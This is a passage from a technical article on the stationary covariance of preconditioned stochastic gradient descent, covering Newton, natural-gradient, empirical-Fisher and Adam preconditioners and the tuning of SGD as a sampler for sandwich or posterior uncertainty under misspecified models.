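Thomas and colleagues derive this exact equation, and Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend it to momentum. For small steps we can drop the third term:

PHΣ + ΣHP = (η/b)PGP.

Preconditioned SGD is plain SGD in different coordinates. If we write θ = P^(1/2)φ, then φ follows plain SGD with curvature P^(1/2)HP^(1/2) and noise P^(1/2)GP^(1/2). When G = H, these two matrices are also equal, so φ spreads evenly in every direction. Converting back to θ gives

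Σ = (η/2b)P.

If the model is correct, the stationary covariance is proportional to the preconditioner P, whatever the curvature. If the model is misspecified, we have to solve the Lyapunov equation, which is easy for a few choices of P.

### Newton's method

Newton's method uses P = H⁻¹. Then PH = I, the left side of the small-step equation is 2Σ, and

Σ = (η/2b)H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

With Newton steps, the covariance of a single iterate therefore has the sandwich shape. The exact equation only changes the factor η/2 to η/(2 − η), so a larger step doesn't distort the shape, although it does in plain SGD.

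The sandwich formula appears because, for a quadratic loss with additive noise, each Newton step moves the iterate a fraction η of the way to the minimum of the current batch's loss. At η = 1, every iterate is the parameter fitted to the latest batch, and its covariance is the sandwich formula with n = b. With smaller steps, the iterate is a weighted average of many such fits and is as accurate as a single fit to b(2 − η)/η examples, which is 1,990 examples when η = 0.01 and b = 10.

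### Inverse noise and natural gradient

With P = G⁻¹, the right side of the small-step equation is (η/b)G⁻¹. Substituting Σ = cH⁻¹ makes the left side 2cG⁻¹, so

Σ = (η/2b)H⁻¹.

Mandt and colleagues use this choice to make SGD approximate a Bayesian posterior, whose covariance is also proportional to H⁻¹. The stationary covariance no longer depends on G, but we still need to know G to run the algorithm.

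Sakrison (1965) is also credited with showing that the inverse noise covariance G⁻¹ is the best preconditioner for shrinking steps. However, the shifted Lyapunov equation gives H⁻¹ as the best choice for steps that shrink as 1/t. The two choices agree up to scale only if G is proportional to H.

Natural gradient descent uses P = F⁻¹. It moves in the direction of steepest descent when we measure distance by the change in the model's predicted distribution rather than in its parameters. Its stationary covariance matches Newton's when F = H and the inverse-noise result when F = G. Linear and logistic regression have F = H, so the covariance has the sandwich shape. In probit regression and neural networks, it generally depends on F, H and G.

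In the earlier single-slope logistic example, H = F = 0.274, and G/H was 0.80, 1.00 or 1.40 depending on the true probabilities. At η/b = 0.01, Newton and natural gradient both give variances of 0.015, 0.018 and 0.026, respectively. The inverse-noise preconditioner gives 0.018 in all three cases.

### The cost in excess loss

The excess loss follows from the same trace argument as for plain SGD, once we multiply the small-step equation on the left by P⁻¹:

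½tr(HΣ) = (η/4b) tr(PG).

This holds whether or not the matrices share eigenvectors. The table collects the results, with d for the number of parameters.

| Preconditioner | Stationary covariance | If G = H | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (plain SGD) | solves HΣ + ΣH = (η/b)G | (η/2b)I | (η/4b) tr(G) |
| H⁻¹ (Newton) | (η/2b)H⁻¹GH⁻¹ | (η/2b)H⁻¹ | (η/4b) tr(H⁻¹G) |
| G⁻¹ (inverse noise) | (η/2b)H⁻¹ | (η/2b)H⁻¹ | (η/4b) d |

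The loss that gradient noise adds under plain SGD depends only on the total noise. Under Newton's method it also depends on direction. Noise in a direction with curvature 0.1 adds ten times as much loss as the same noise in a direction with curvature 1, because Newton's method takes steps ten times as long there for the same gradient.

This example again uses H = diag(1, 0.1), with noise of variance 1 in each direction and correlation 0.5. At η/b = 0.01, plain SGD has variances of 0.005 and 0.05 and an excess loss of 0.005. Newton steps give variances of 0.005 and 0.5 and an excess loss of 0.0275.

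That comparison is a little unfair because Newton also converges ten times as fast in the flat direction. If we divide Newton's step size by ten, the two methods behave identically in the flat direction. Newton's variance in the steep direction is then 0.0005, and its excess loss is 0.00275, about half that of plain SGD. In general, when both methods converge equally fast in the flattest direction, Newton's excess loss is at most that of plain SGD, to leading order.

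### An experiment with 20 parameters

Thomas and colleagues test how the shape of the noise affects these methods on a quadratic loss with 20 parameters and curvatures 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 400. The noise covariance is proportional to H, I or H⁻¹, always with a trace of 20, so a bound based on total noise is the same in all three cases. They use the exact Hessian for Newton and tune a constant step size for each method. The table shows the number of steps needed to bring the expected excess loss down to 0.01, which they can calculate without simulating any runs because the loss is quadratic. The column for tr(H⁻¹G) follows from their set-up.

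| Noise covariance | tr(H⁻¹G) | Plain SGD | SGD with momentum | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to H | 0.14 | 2,090 | 1,743 | 29 |
| I | 1.60 | 1,941 | 1,727 | 315 |
| proportional to H⁻¹ | 13.6 | 1,731 | 1,705 | 2,663 |

The formula for the excess loss accounts well for Newton's results. With b = 1, the excess loss falls below 0.01 only if η is below about 0.04/tr(H⁻¹G), which is 0.29, 0.025 and 0.0029 in the three cases. The best step sizes that Thomas and colleagues report are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.003. The number of steps is roughly inversely proportional to the step size, so it rises about 90-fold from the first case to the last.

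For plain SGD, the formula predicts the same excess loss in all three cases, and the step counts differ by only about 20%. This difference comes from the finite-step correction. When the noise is strongest in the steepest directions, SGD needs a slightly smaller step size.

In the last row, Newton takes more steps than plain SGD because of the starting point, even though it has the lower excess loss when the two converge equally fast in the flattest direction. If every parameter starts at 1, the theory reproduces all the step counts for plain SGD and Newton to within about 4%. The initial excess loss is then 1,435, of which only 0.5 is in the flattest direction. Plain SGD removes the rest quickly because it converges fast in steep directions. Newton shrinks the error by about 0.3% per step in every direction, so it takes more than half its run to reduce the excess loss from 1,435 to 0.5.

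A single full Newton step at the start would reduce the expected excess loss to about 6.8. Continuing with a small constant step size would bring the total to about 1,660 steps, slightly fewer than plain SGD, though plain SGD could also benefit from a varying step size. The last row therefore shows that noise in flat directions slows Newton's method, but the ranking of the two methods depends on keeping the step size constant.

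The ranking also depends on the target excess loss. For a target of 1, Newton needs at most 19 steps and plain SGD at least 42. But the advantage of momentum mostly disappears at low targets. Momentum multiplies the excess loss at a given step size, so it requires smaller steps, which cancels most of the gain in speed.

Thomas and colleagues found G and H closely aligned in small image classifiers, and conclude that common loss functions are in the regime that favours second-order methods. But the alignment they measured mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, whereas a few noisy flat directions could dominate tr(H⁻¹G). Practical methods often limit this risk with damping, which uses P = (H + αI)⁻¹ for some small α and so keeps the step in every direction at most 1/α times as long as in plain SGD.

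### The empirical Fisher dispute

Calculating H or F for a large model takes a lot of compute, but the gradients of individual examples are already available during training. Many methods therefore replace the curvature matrix with the empirical Fisher matrix, which is proportional to G at the minimum. Kunstner and colleagues examine the arguments for this substitution.

One argument is that the empirical Fisher is a Gauss-Newton matrix. The Gauss-Newton method splits the loss into an inner and an outer function and keeps only the curvature of the outer one. Usually the inner function is the model's output and the outer one is the negative log-likelihood. For standard regression and classification losses, this choice gives F. If the inner function is instead the probability of the observed label and the outer one is −log, the result is exactly ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ.

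Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but show that the second split has no useful approximation guarantee. In least squares, the probability contains an exponential, which the logarithm undoes. The split includes the curvature of the logarithm but leaves out that of the exponential, which is why the empirical Fisher vanishes when a model fits every example, even though the curvature doesn't.

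Far from a minimum, the empirical Fisher also contains the squared average gradient, so dividing by it makes the step shorter as the gradient grows. In full-batch tests, Kunstner and colleagues found that preconditioning with the empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset but produced badly scaled steps on another. On a housing regression, some of the steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. In *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, Martens (2014) also considers the empirical Fisher much less useful than F as a curvature matrix.

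In the earlier example of fitting a mean, H = I and the data have variances 4 and 0.25. Newton and natural gradient are the same as plain SGD here, and give stationary variances of 0.02 and 0.00125 at η/b = 0.01. Preconditioning with G⁻¹ makes both stationary variances 0.005. But although the loss is equally curved in both directions, the method now converges 16 times as slowly in the noisy direction as in the quiet one. It is also unstable if η exceeds 0.5, because its steps in the quiet direction are four times as long as those of plain SGD.

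Methods based on the empirical Fisher could still be useful. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that they may work by adapting to noise, taking shorter steps where the gradient is unreliable, and Thomas and colleagues raise the same possibility. If H and G share eigenvectors, every direction contributes equally to the excess loss when P = G⁻¹, which is a sensible result for a method that adapts to noise.

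The definition of "Fisher information" can also change a theoretical result. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda define it as the second moment of the loss gradient, and find that natural gradient descent keeps fluctuating even without gradient noise. With one parameter, the iterate alternates between ±√(η/2h), because the method divides by a squared gradient that shrinks near the minimum. The true Fisher information stays fixed as the gradient shrinks, so natural gradient descent using it would converge with a stable step size.

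### Adam and sign-based methods

Adam, the most common optimiser for large neural networks, divides each coordinate of an averaged gradient by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who invented Adam, described this running average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher information. Near a minimum, when the steps are small, the running average mostly estimates the diagonal of G/b. Adam's preconditioner is therefore about √b · diag(G)^(−1/2), where diag(G) keeps only the diagonal of G.

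If H and G are diagonal in the parameters' own coordinates, the preconditioned equation gives

Σ = (η/(2√b)) H⁻¹G^(1/2).

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derive this result from a continuous-time model of Adam, and the result matches their simulations. In the mean-fitting example, the noisy direction has 16 times the variance of the quiet one under plain SGD, 4 times under Adam, and the same variance with G⁻¹ as the preconditioner.

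Adam's excess loss is (η/(4√b)) Σᵢ √Gᵢᵢ. This formula holds for any eigenvectors of H, because Adam's preconditioner is diagonal and tr(PG) therefore uses only the diagonal of G. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles Adam's excess loss but quadruples plain SGD's, as Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues confirm on a quadratic loss.

The same paper analyses SignSGD, which moves every parameter by η in the direction that lowers the batch loss. Noise doesn't change the step size, but it makes the direction less reliable. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the average sign of the gradient at a small displacement δ is about √(2/π) · hδ/s, so the average step towards the minimum shrinks as the noise grows. The stationary variance is about √(π/2) · ηs/(2h), or 1.25 times the formula for Adam. If the noise is heavy-tailed enough to have infinite variance, G doesn't exist and plain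 SGD has no stationary covariance, but SignSGD still has one.

Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, further limits the effect of noise. AdamW applies this shrinkage separately from the rescaled gradient. With decay coefficient ω, the variance in a direction with curvature h is (η/2) · s/(h + ωs), where s is now the standard deviation of the mini-batch gradient. This variance never exceeds η/(2ω), however large the noise, because AdamW scales down the gradient as noise grows but leaves the decay unchanged.

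All of these formulas assume that the noise stays constant near the minimum. Liu, Ziyin and Ueda instead assume that the noise vanishes as the iterates approach the minimum, as it would in a network that fits every training example. They treat Adam's preconditioner as a full matrix and find a covariance proportional to η²I, independent of H. With one parameter and no noise, the iterate jumps between η/2 and −η/2. Their result is compatible with the earlier formulas, which apply when the gradients of individual examples still differ at the minimum instead of all vanishing there.

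### Is Adam's scaling a form of curvature?

Adam may still reflect curvature indirectly. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with Gaussian inputs and labels that a linear model fits exactly. It proves that half the second moment of a single example's gradient lies between ℓH and 3ℓH, where ℓ is the current expected loss. With a batch size of 1, dividing by the root of the mean squared gradient is therefore similar to dividing by the root of the curvature, apart from a common factor that changes with the loss.

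In experiments with small neural networks on several synthetic tasks and on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, Adam and a preconditioner based on the inverse square root of the Gauss-Newton matrix performed similarly with small batches. The two methods differed with full batches, because the squared average gradient then determines Adam's scaling.

The proof requires the labels to fit the model, and constant label noise would also keep the second moment roughly proportional to H. Unequal noise breaks this proportionality. In the earlier regression with noise variance 1 + x₁², the curvature is the same in both directions but G = diag(4, 2), so Adam takes steps about 30% shorter for the first coefficient. Liu, Bansal and colleagues expect the similarity to extend to large-scale training, where the variance of the gradient tends to exceed its squared mean. That should depend on the amount of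 noise and on how nearly proportional G and H are.

Other recent optimisers fit into the same framework, which separates a preconditioner into a set of directions, a scale for each direction, and a power. Adam works along the individual parameters. Shampoo and SOAP use directions built from two smaller matrices for each weight matrix, which takes much less computation than finding the eigenvectors of the full Gauss-Newton matrix. They scale those directions differently from each other. Muon is equivalent to Shampoo without the running average that estimates the directions. Because Muon recomputes its preconditioner from the current gradient, the equation with a fixed P doesn't describe it directly, just as it doesn't describe SignSGD.

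Σ also depends on the directions along which the preconditioner rescales the gradient. A diagonal preconditioner can't correct for misalignment between the parameter axes and the eigenvectors of H, so Adam's covariance generally differs from H⁻¹G^(1/2) when H isn't diagonal.

### Step size, batch size and momentum

For any fixed P, the small-step covariance is proportional to η/b, so changing the step size or the batch size rescales Σ without changing its shape. Adam's preconditioner depends on b, so its covariance is proportional to η/√b instead, and a batch four times as large allows a step size twice as large with the same covariance. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues recommend this square-root rule for AdamW, with the weight decay coefficient multiplied by the same factor as the step size. They tested it on a language model with 160 million parameters.

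For momentum, let m be the fraction of the previous step that SGD keeps, which is 1 − μ in the earlier notation. If H and G share eigenvectors, the exact variance in a direction with curvature h and noise g is

(η/(2b(1 − m))) · (g/h) / (1 − ηh/(2(1 + m))).

Thomas and colleagues derive this formula, as do Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, and Xu and Zhang in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024). With m = 0.9, momentum multiplies the variance by about 10. Reducing the step size tenfold to compensate nearly eliminates the finite-step correction, which adds only 3% to the variance at ηh = 0.1. For plain SGD at ηh = 1, the correction doubles the small-step variance.

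The small-step result that momentum changes only the scale of Σ can fail when H and G don't share eigenvectors. The exact equation of Liu, Ziyin and Ueda contains a term that weakens correlations between directions of different curvature. This term is negligible only if ηh is far below (1 − m)², which is 0.01 for m = 0.9.

In the two-parameter example with noise correlation 0.5, plain SGD with small steps gives the iterates a correlation of 0.29. With m = 0.9, η = 0.01 and b = 10, the variances are almost the same but the correlation falls to 0.21. With η = 0.1 and b = 100, it falls to 0.06. Momentum makes the steep coordinate overshoot and oscillate around the minimum, so the products of its responses to past noise and the flat coordinate's slower responses change sign and partly cancel.

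In a neural network, the step size can also change H and G. Xu and Zhang train an image classifier on inputs altered to raise its loss, using m = 0.9, and cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 after 100 epochs (passes through the data). Stability requires every curvature to be below 2(1 + m)/η, so the cut raises this limit from 38 to 380. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest curvatures roughly quadruple and the noise variance in the same directions roughly doubles. According to the small-step formula, the variance of the weights in those directions falls tenfold at the cut, then roughly halves with the ratio of noise to curvature.

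## SGD as a sampler for uncertainty when the model is wrong

SGD keeps moving around the minimum, so the spread of its iterates can serve as a measure of uncertainty. This is attractive for large datasets, where standard sampling methods need many full passes through the data. The step size and preconditioner determine the covariance of the iterates, so we have to decide which covariance we want. For a correct model, the natural choice is H⁻¹/n. For a wrong model, we could choose either the covariance of the Bayesian posterior, which is still close to H⁻¹/n, or the covariance of the fitted parameter across datasets, which is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n.

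### Why the two covariances differ

A posterior density is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the likelihood is exp(−nLₙ(θ)), where Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. Near the fitted parameter θ̂,

nLₙ(θ) ≈ nLₙ(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(nH)(θ − θ̂).

The likelihood is therefore roughly a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹/n. The prior hardly matters for large n because it doesn't grow with the data. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise, and Kleijn and van der Vaart extended it to misspecified models in 2012. *Variational bagging* (2025) states their result and concludes that credible sets, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence sets, generally have the wrong coverage when the model is wrong.

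The posterior covariance does not include G because the posterior uses the loss surface of a single dataset. That surface has curvature H however much the individual gradients vary, but their variation affects how much θ̂ changes from one dataset to the next.

In the earlier regression with noise variance 1 + x₁², if the model assumes a noise variance of 1, its 95% credible intervals contain the two true coefficients in only 67% and 83% of datasets, respectively. Estimating a single noise variance gives 2 and raises coverage to 83% and 95%. In the single-slope logistic example, coverage is 90% when G/H = 1.40 but 97% when G/H = 0.80, so the intervals can also be too wide. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) likewise notes that credible sets can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the true distribution.

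### Which one to report

The posterior describes what to believe about θ given this dataset, assuming that some member of the model family produced it. It lets us include prior information and average predictions over the plausible parameters. These are good reasons to want it when the model is nearly right, but it's less obvious what a posterior probability for θ means when the model is clearly wrong.

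The posterior also depends on the scale of the loss. If we multiply the loss by c, the minimum stays in the same place, but H grows by a factor of c and the posterior covariance shrinks by the same factor. The model fixes the scale when the loss comes from a likelihood, but the scale of other robust losses is arbitrary, and so is the width of their "posterior". The sandwich covariance doesn't change, because G grows by c², which cancels the factor of 1/c from each of the two inverses of H.

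The main argument for the sandwich is coverage. The 2022 review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* adds that the sandwich is the lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators when the true model is unknown. An interval based on a smaller variance therefore implies more accuracy than any unbiased estimator can achieve.

The sandwich covariance measures how far θ̂ may be from θ⋆, the best parameter of a wrong model, but not how wrong that model is. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, a sandwich interval for the slope has the right coverage, but the best-fitting slope would change if the inputs came from a different range.

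If readers will take an interval to show how much the estimate could change with new data, the sandwich covariance is the one to report. The bagged posterior of Huggins and Miller is a compromise that averages the posteriors from many resampled datasets. When these datasets are the same size as the original, the bagged posterior's covariance is approximately the sum of the sandwich and ordinary posterior covariances, so it is wider than either.

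### Tuning SGD to match the posterior

Mandt and colleagues chose the posterior as their target. They treat both the posterior and the stationary distribution as Gaussians centred on θ̂ and minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior. With d parameters, this divergence is

½[n tr(HΣ) − log|nH| − log|Σ| − d].

The trace identity for the excess loss replaces tr(HΣ) with (η/2b)tr(G). Because Σ is proportional to η/b, log|Σ| is d log(η/b) plus a constant. The part that depends on the step size is therefore

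(nη/4b) tr(G) − (d/2) log(η/b),

and its minimum is at

η = (2b/n) · d/tr(G).

At this step size, the average excess loss is d/(2n), as it is under the posterior. But tuning the step size can't change the shape of the distribution of SGD's iterates, so plain SGD generally doesn't reproduce the posterior even when the model is correct. For example, for a correct model with H = diag(1, 0.1), the posterior variances are 1/n and 10/n, while the tuned SGD has a variance of about 1.8/n in both directions.

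As the previous section showed, the full preconditioner P = G⁻¹ gives a covariance proportional to H⁻¹, and a step size of 2b/n makes it exactly H⁻¹/n. To save computation, Mandt and colleagues also propose a preconditioner that uses only the diagonal entries of G.

They tested the three versions on the wine, protein and skin-segmentation data, with batches of 100, 100 and 10,000 respectively. They fitted a Gaussian to the iterates and compared it with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the two Gaussians, which are zero when they match exactly.

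| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with the tuned step size | 18.7 | 1000.9 | 0.471 |
| Diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| Full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds artificial Gaussian noise to each SGD step, and variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior directly. The full preconditioner does best on all three datasets, so the shape of the noise matters much more here than a single step size.

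On the skin data, the diagonal preconditioner did worse than a single step size, which shouldn't happen if it were the best diagonal choice. The proof that it is the best choice treats the matrix ΣP⁻¹ as independent of P, which is generally false. For example, when H = diag(1, 0.1) and G has the same diagonal entries with a noise correlation of 0.95, the divergence is 0.73 with the best single step size and 1.16 with the diagonal formula. Strongly correlated gradient noise could therefore explain the skin result. This gap in the proof doesn't affect the full preconditioner, because G⁻¹ matches the posterior exactly in this theory.

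That match holds for a wrong model too, but the intervals from SGD then inherit the posterior's coverage.

### Letting the dataset grow as the steps shrink

Mandt and colleagues informally combined the limits of small steps and large datasets. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*, take both limits together. The step size η shrinks as a power of n, and the batch size b either stays fixed or grows as a power of n. They scale up the displacement from θ̂ and prove that the whole path converges to an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process. If η/b shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the right scaling factor is √n, the same as for the posterior and the fitted parameter, so we can compare all three on one scale.

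The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, a correct model, or batches large enough for the noise in a single step to be Gaussian. To extend it from paths to stationary distributions, Negrea and colleagues assume that no probability escapes to infinity as n grows.

They use the limit to work out how to tune for each target. The table's last column gives the approximate number of passes through the data needed for one effectively independent draw.

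| Target covariance | P | Step size | Added noise | Passes per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H⁻¹/n | G⁻¹ | 2b/n | none | largest eigenvalue of H⁻¹G |
| H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n | H⁻¹ | 2b/n | none | 1 |
| (w₁H⁻¹GH⁻¹ + w₂H⁻¹)/n | H⁻¹ | 2w₁b/n | Gaussian | 1/w₁ |

The sandwich row follows from the earlier result for Newton steps, where each iterate is about as accurate as a fit to 2b/η fresh examples. Setting η = 2b/n makes this number equal to n. This tuning requires only H, because the gradient noise already has covariance G.

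The mixed target in the last row explains a known flaw of SGLD. In its standard form, w₂ = 1, so the artificial noise alone already gives the posterior covariance. Mini-batch noise adds a multiple of the sandwich covariance. This excess disappears only as the step size goes to zero, and tiny steps require many more passes over the data per draw.

In a simulation with a deliberately misspecified Gaussian model, the clouds of draws from each tuning matched the predicted shapes. SGD needed 1.1 passes per draw with P = H⁻¹ (predicted 1.0) and 2.3 with P = G⁻¹ (predicted 2.8). In a logistic regression on a million airline flights, preconditioning reduced the passes per draw from 150 to 1.2. This regression can't show which target a method reaches, however, because H and G were numerically indistinguishable.

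A Poisson regression on 150,000 flights is a better test of misspecification. The delay data contain many more zeros than a Poisson model allows, so H and G differ considerably in scale. SGD and SGLD, both with P = H⁻¹, gave clearly different spreads, and each spread matched its prediction. Without a preconditioner, the algorithms diverged at comparable step sizes.

Negrea and colleagues also correct Mandt and colleagues' claim that averaging the iterates over one pass can produce one posterior draw. The claim assumes a correct model, and one pass is too short. With P = H⁻¹ and a step size of 2b/n, the average over one pass has only 57% of the variance given by the long-run formula. In the Gaussian simulation, that formula was close for averages over eight passes but not for averages over one.

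### Large steps and noise that varies with position

The step size 2b/n grows with the batch size b. With n = 5,000 examples, it is 0.0064 for a batch of 16 and 0.2 for a batch of 500. Wang, Ding and Huggins argue that the continuous-time theory fails for the batch of 500 because it omits the effect of finite steps and assumes that the gradient noise is the same everywhere.

To include both effects, let P absorb the step size, and write C̄ for the covariance of the mini-batch noise averaged over the stationary distribution. For a quadratic loss, the earlier exact equation becomes

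PHΣ + ΣHP = P(C̄ + HΣH)P.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda had already pointed out that their discrete-time equation remains valid when the noise depends on position, as long as we can express C̄ in terms of Σ. In their regression tests they used the approximation C̄ = H/b. With 1,000 examples and batches of 100, their predictions were much better than those of the continuous-time theory but slightly too large, which they attributed to the approximation. If they drew each batch without repeats, the finite-dataset correction would also have reduced the true noise by 10%.

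Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, found C̄ exactly for one case, linear regression with Gaussian inputs, a correct linear mean and constant noise variance σ². For an unlimited supply of data,

C̄ = (1/b)[σ²H + HΣH + tr(HΣ)H].

When H = I, the terms containing Σ reduce to the earlier correction for least squares. At a fixed step size, their effect depends strongly on the batch size. With 50 independent standard normal inputs and a step size of 0.1, the stationary variance exceeds the small-step formula by 44% for batches of 10 and by 8% for batches of 100. Finite steps alone would add only 5% in both cases. Ziyin and colleagues therefore conclude that varying noise is the main source of extra spread for small batches, and finite steps for large ones.

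Wang and colleagues extend this to other models, including wrong ones. They approximate the loss of each example separately by a quadratic. If example i has gradient gᵢ and curvature Hᵢ at θ̂, its gradient at a displacement δ is gᵢ + Hᵢδ. The mean gradient is Hδ. Taking the covariance over examples and then averaging over δ gives

C̄ = (1/b)[G + mean(HᵢΣHᵢ) − HΣH].

The cross terms between gᵢ and Hᵢδ vanish because δ averages to zero. The formula assumes batches drawn with replacement and no regularisation. For batches without repeats, we multiply C̄ by (n − b)/(n − 1). Since G comes from the observed gradients, the formula holds even when the likelihood is wrong. It reduces to the formula of Ziyin and colleagues when the inputs are Gaussian and the linear model is correct.

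To tune SGD, we put the target covariance in place of Σ, compute C̄, and solve for P. Wang and colleagues do this with a general numerical root-finder. A simpler route is to multiply the exact equation by P⁻¹ on both sides:

HΣP⁻¹ + P⁻¹ΣH = C̄ + HΣH.

Everything except P⁻¹ is now known, so this is a Lyapunov equation for P⁻¹, which standard linear algebra routines can solve directly.

For losses that aren't quadratic, Wang and colleagues show that the approximation's relative error in the stationary covariance is at most a constant times √η, where η is a single small step size. They assume that each example's loss is smooth and convex and that the average loss has curvature bounded away from zero. They have no such guarantee for neural networks.

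### How large the corrections are at the sandwich target

When Σ is the sandwich covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, the finite-step term HΣH equals G/n. The gradient noise covariance is about G/b, so the finite-step term is b/n times as large. With P = (2b/n)H⁻¹ and batches drawn with replacement, the stationary covariance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − b/n). With 5,000 examples, the excess is negligible for batches of 16 and about 11% for batches of 500.

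Drawing each batch without repeats removes this error. The noise covariance falls to (1 − b/n)G/b, and adding G/n brings the total back to G/b. The continuous-time rule for the sandwich is therefore correct at any batch size below n if the noise doesn't vary with position. The same cancellation occurs in Liu and colleagues' formula for the step size that best approximates a posterior when the noise is proportional to H. For one parameter with curvature h, its solution is exactly 2b/(nh), as in the continuous-time theory.

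The effect of varying noise, by contrast, is proportionally the same at every batch size if the target is fixed, because the iterates spread equally far. For d independent standard normal inputs and a sandwich covariance proportional to I, the gradient noise grows by (d + 1)/n, or about 1% with 50 parameters and 5,000 examples. Heavy-tailed inputs or fewer examples per parameter increase this effect.

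### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the new equation most directly by measuring the distance between the predicted and actual covariance matrices at fixed step sizes, using Poisson regression with batches of 32. On simulated data for which the Poisson model was correct, the distance at a step size of 0.1 was 0.030 for their equation and 0.237 for the continuous-time one. At a step size of 0.5, the distances were 0.202 and 0.545. On the German credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants and don't fit a Poisson model, the distances were 0.004 and 0.037 at the smaller step size, and 0.041 and 0.124 at the larger one. In a tiny neural network with hidden layers of two and three units, their equation also stayed accurate at step sizes where the continuous-time one failed. These results are good evidence that both corrections matter when the step size is large.

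The tuning experiments are more demanding, because each rule must give a P that produces the sandwich covariance. The main simulated dataset has 5,000 examples and 50 standard normal inputs. The noise variance is 1 + ‖x‖², and 1% of the responses are outliers, shifted by 5 and with noise five times as large. The model is an ordinary linear regression.

Wang and colleagues compare their own rule with the continuous-time rule and the rule of Ziyin and colleagues, which assumes a correct model. In the Poisson experiments, they replace the rule of Ziyin and colleagues with a discrete-time rule that has constant noise proportional to H. The error is the distance from the target covariance divided by the size of the target, so a covariance of zero would have an error of 1. All figures are averages over 30 runs with the standard log loss.

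| Data | Batch | Continuous time | Wang and colleagues | Rule with simpler noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear regression | 16 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.995 |
| | 10% of data | 0.975 | 0.672 | 0.996 |
| Boston housing | 16 | 0.247 | 0.337 | 9.2 × 10⁸ |
| | 10% of data | 0.589 | 0.352 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Simulated Poisson | 16 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.672 |
| | 10% of data | 0.230 | 0.211 | 0.991 |
| German credit | 16 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.982 |
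| | 10% of data | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.997 |

The new rule's error hardly changes with batch size. The new rule beats the continuous-time rule on every dataset when the batch is large, but has no clear advantage with batches of 16. On Boston housing, the continuous-time rule did better, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.194 to 0.310 against 0.262 to 0.405).

The rule that assumes a correct model underestimates the gradient noise on these data, so the steps it gives for the target spread are too long. This explains the very large errors on Boston housing.

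On the simulated linear regression, even the new rule has an error of 0.67, only a third lower than the error from reporting no uncertainty at all. Part of this may be sampling error, since estimating a 50 × 50 covariance matrix from about 110 independent draws would give an error of this size even with perfect tuning. On Boston housing, the ordinary posterior has an error of 0.358, so SGD with the new tuning was no closer to the sandwich than the posterior was.

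It's also unclear why the continuous-time rule deteriorates so much in the simulated linear regression. By the calculation above, large batches should inflate its covariance by about 12% at most. If the remaining error came from sampling, the total would rise from 0.67 to about 0.76, well short of 0.975. Errors in the matrices, which the procedure estimates from a subsample, may contribute. The changes in the two Poisson experiments are much smaller and fit the theory better.

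Two of the comparison rules may also be weaker than they need to be. For the continuous-time rule, Wang and colleagues choose P from the equation HΣ + ΣH = PG/b, which is generally valid only if the matrices commute. The rule of Negrea and colleagues, P = (2b/n)H⁻¹, doesn't have this restriction. The difference should be small in the simulated regression, where H and G are both nearly proportional to the identity, but it could matter for Boston housing. In the simulated Poisson data the model is correct, so with small batches the constant-noise rule should do almost as well as the continuous-time one, but its error is three times as large. This may be partly because the published algorithm sets the noise covariance to H instead of H/b.

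A better covariance did not improve calibration in the simulated regression. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by how far the quantiles of the true parameters depart from a uniform distribution. With large batches, the calibration error was 0.174 for their rule and 0.179 for the continuous-time rule, a difference well within the uncertainty. The posterior's error was 0.418. For intervals on these data, choosing the sandwich covariance over the posterior mattered far more than refining the equation used to reach the sandwich.

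They repeated the linear regressions with a robust loss, based on the β-divergence, that gives less weight to observations that are improbable under the model. On the simulated data with large batches, the covariance error was 0.748 for their rule and 1.006 for the continuous-time rule. On Boston housing, the errors were 1.398 and 3.126, both larger than the error from estimating the covariance as zero.

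### The cost with many parameters

The tuning procedure first estimates H and G from a subsample of m examples. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes about md² operations, plus d³ for the matrix algebra, and memory for d² numbers. Each SGD step then needs about bd operations for the gradient and d² to multiply by P. The multiplication is a small part of the total when the batch size b is much larger than d, which is one reason to use large batches. In timing tests with up to 50 parameters, computing P took at most 4 milliseconds, while ten passes of SGD took between 1.5 and 3 seconds.

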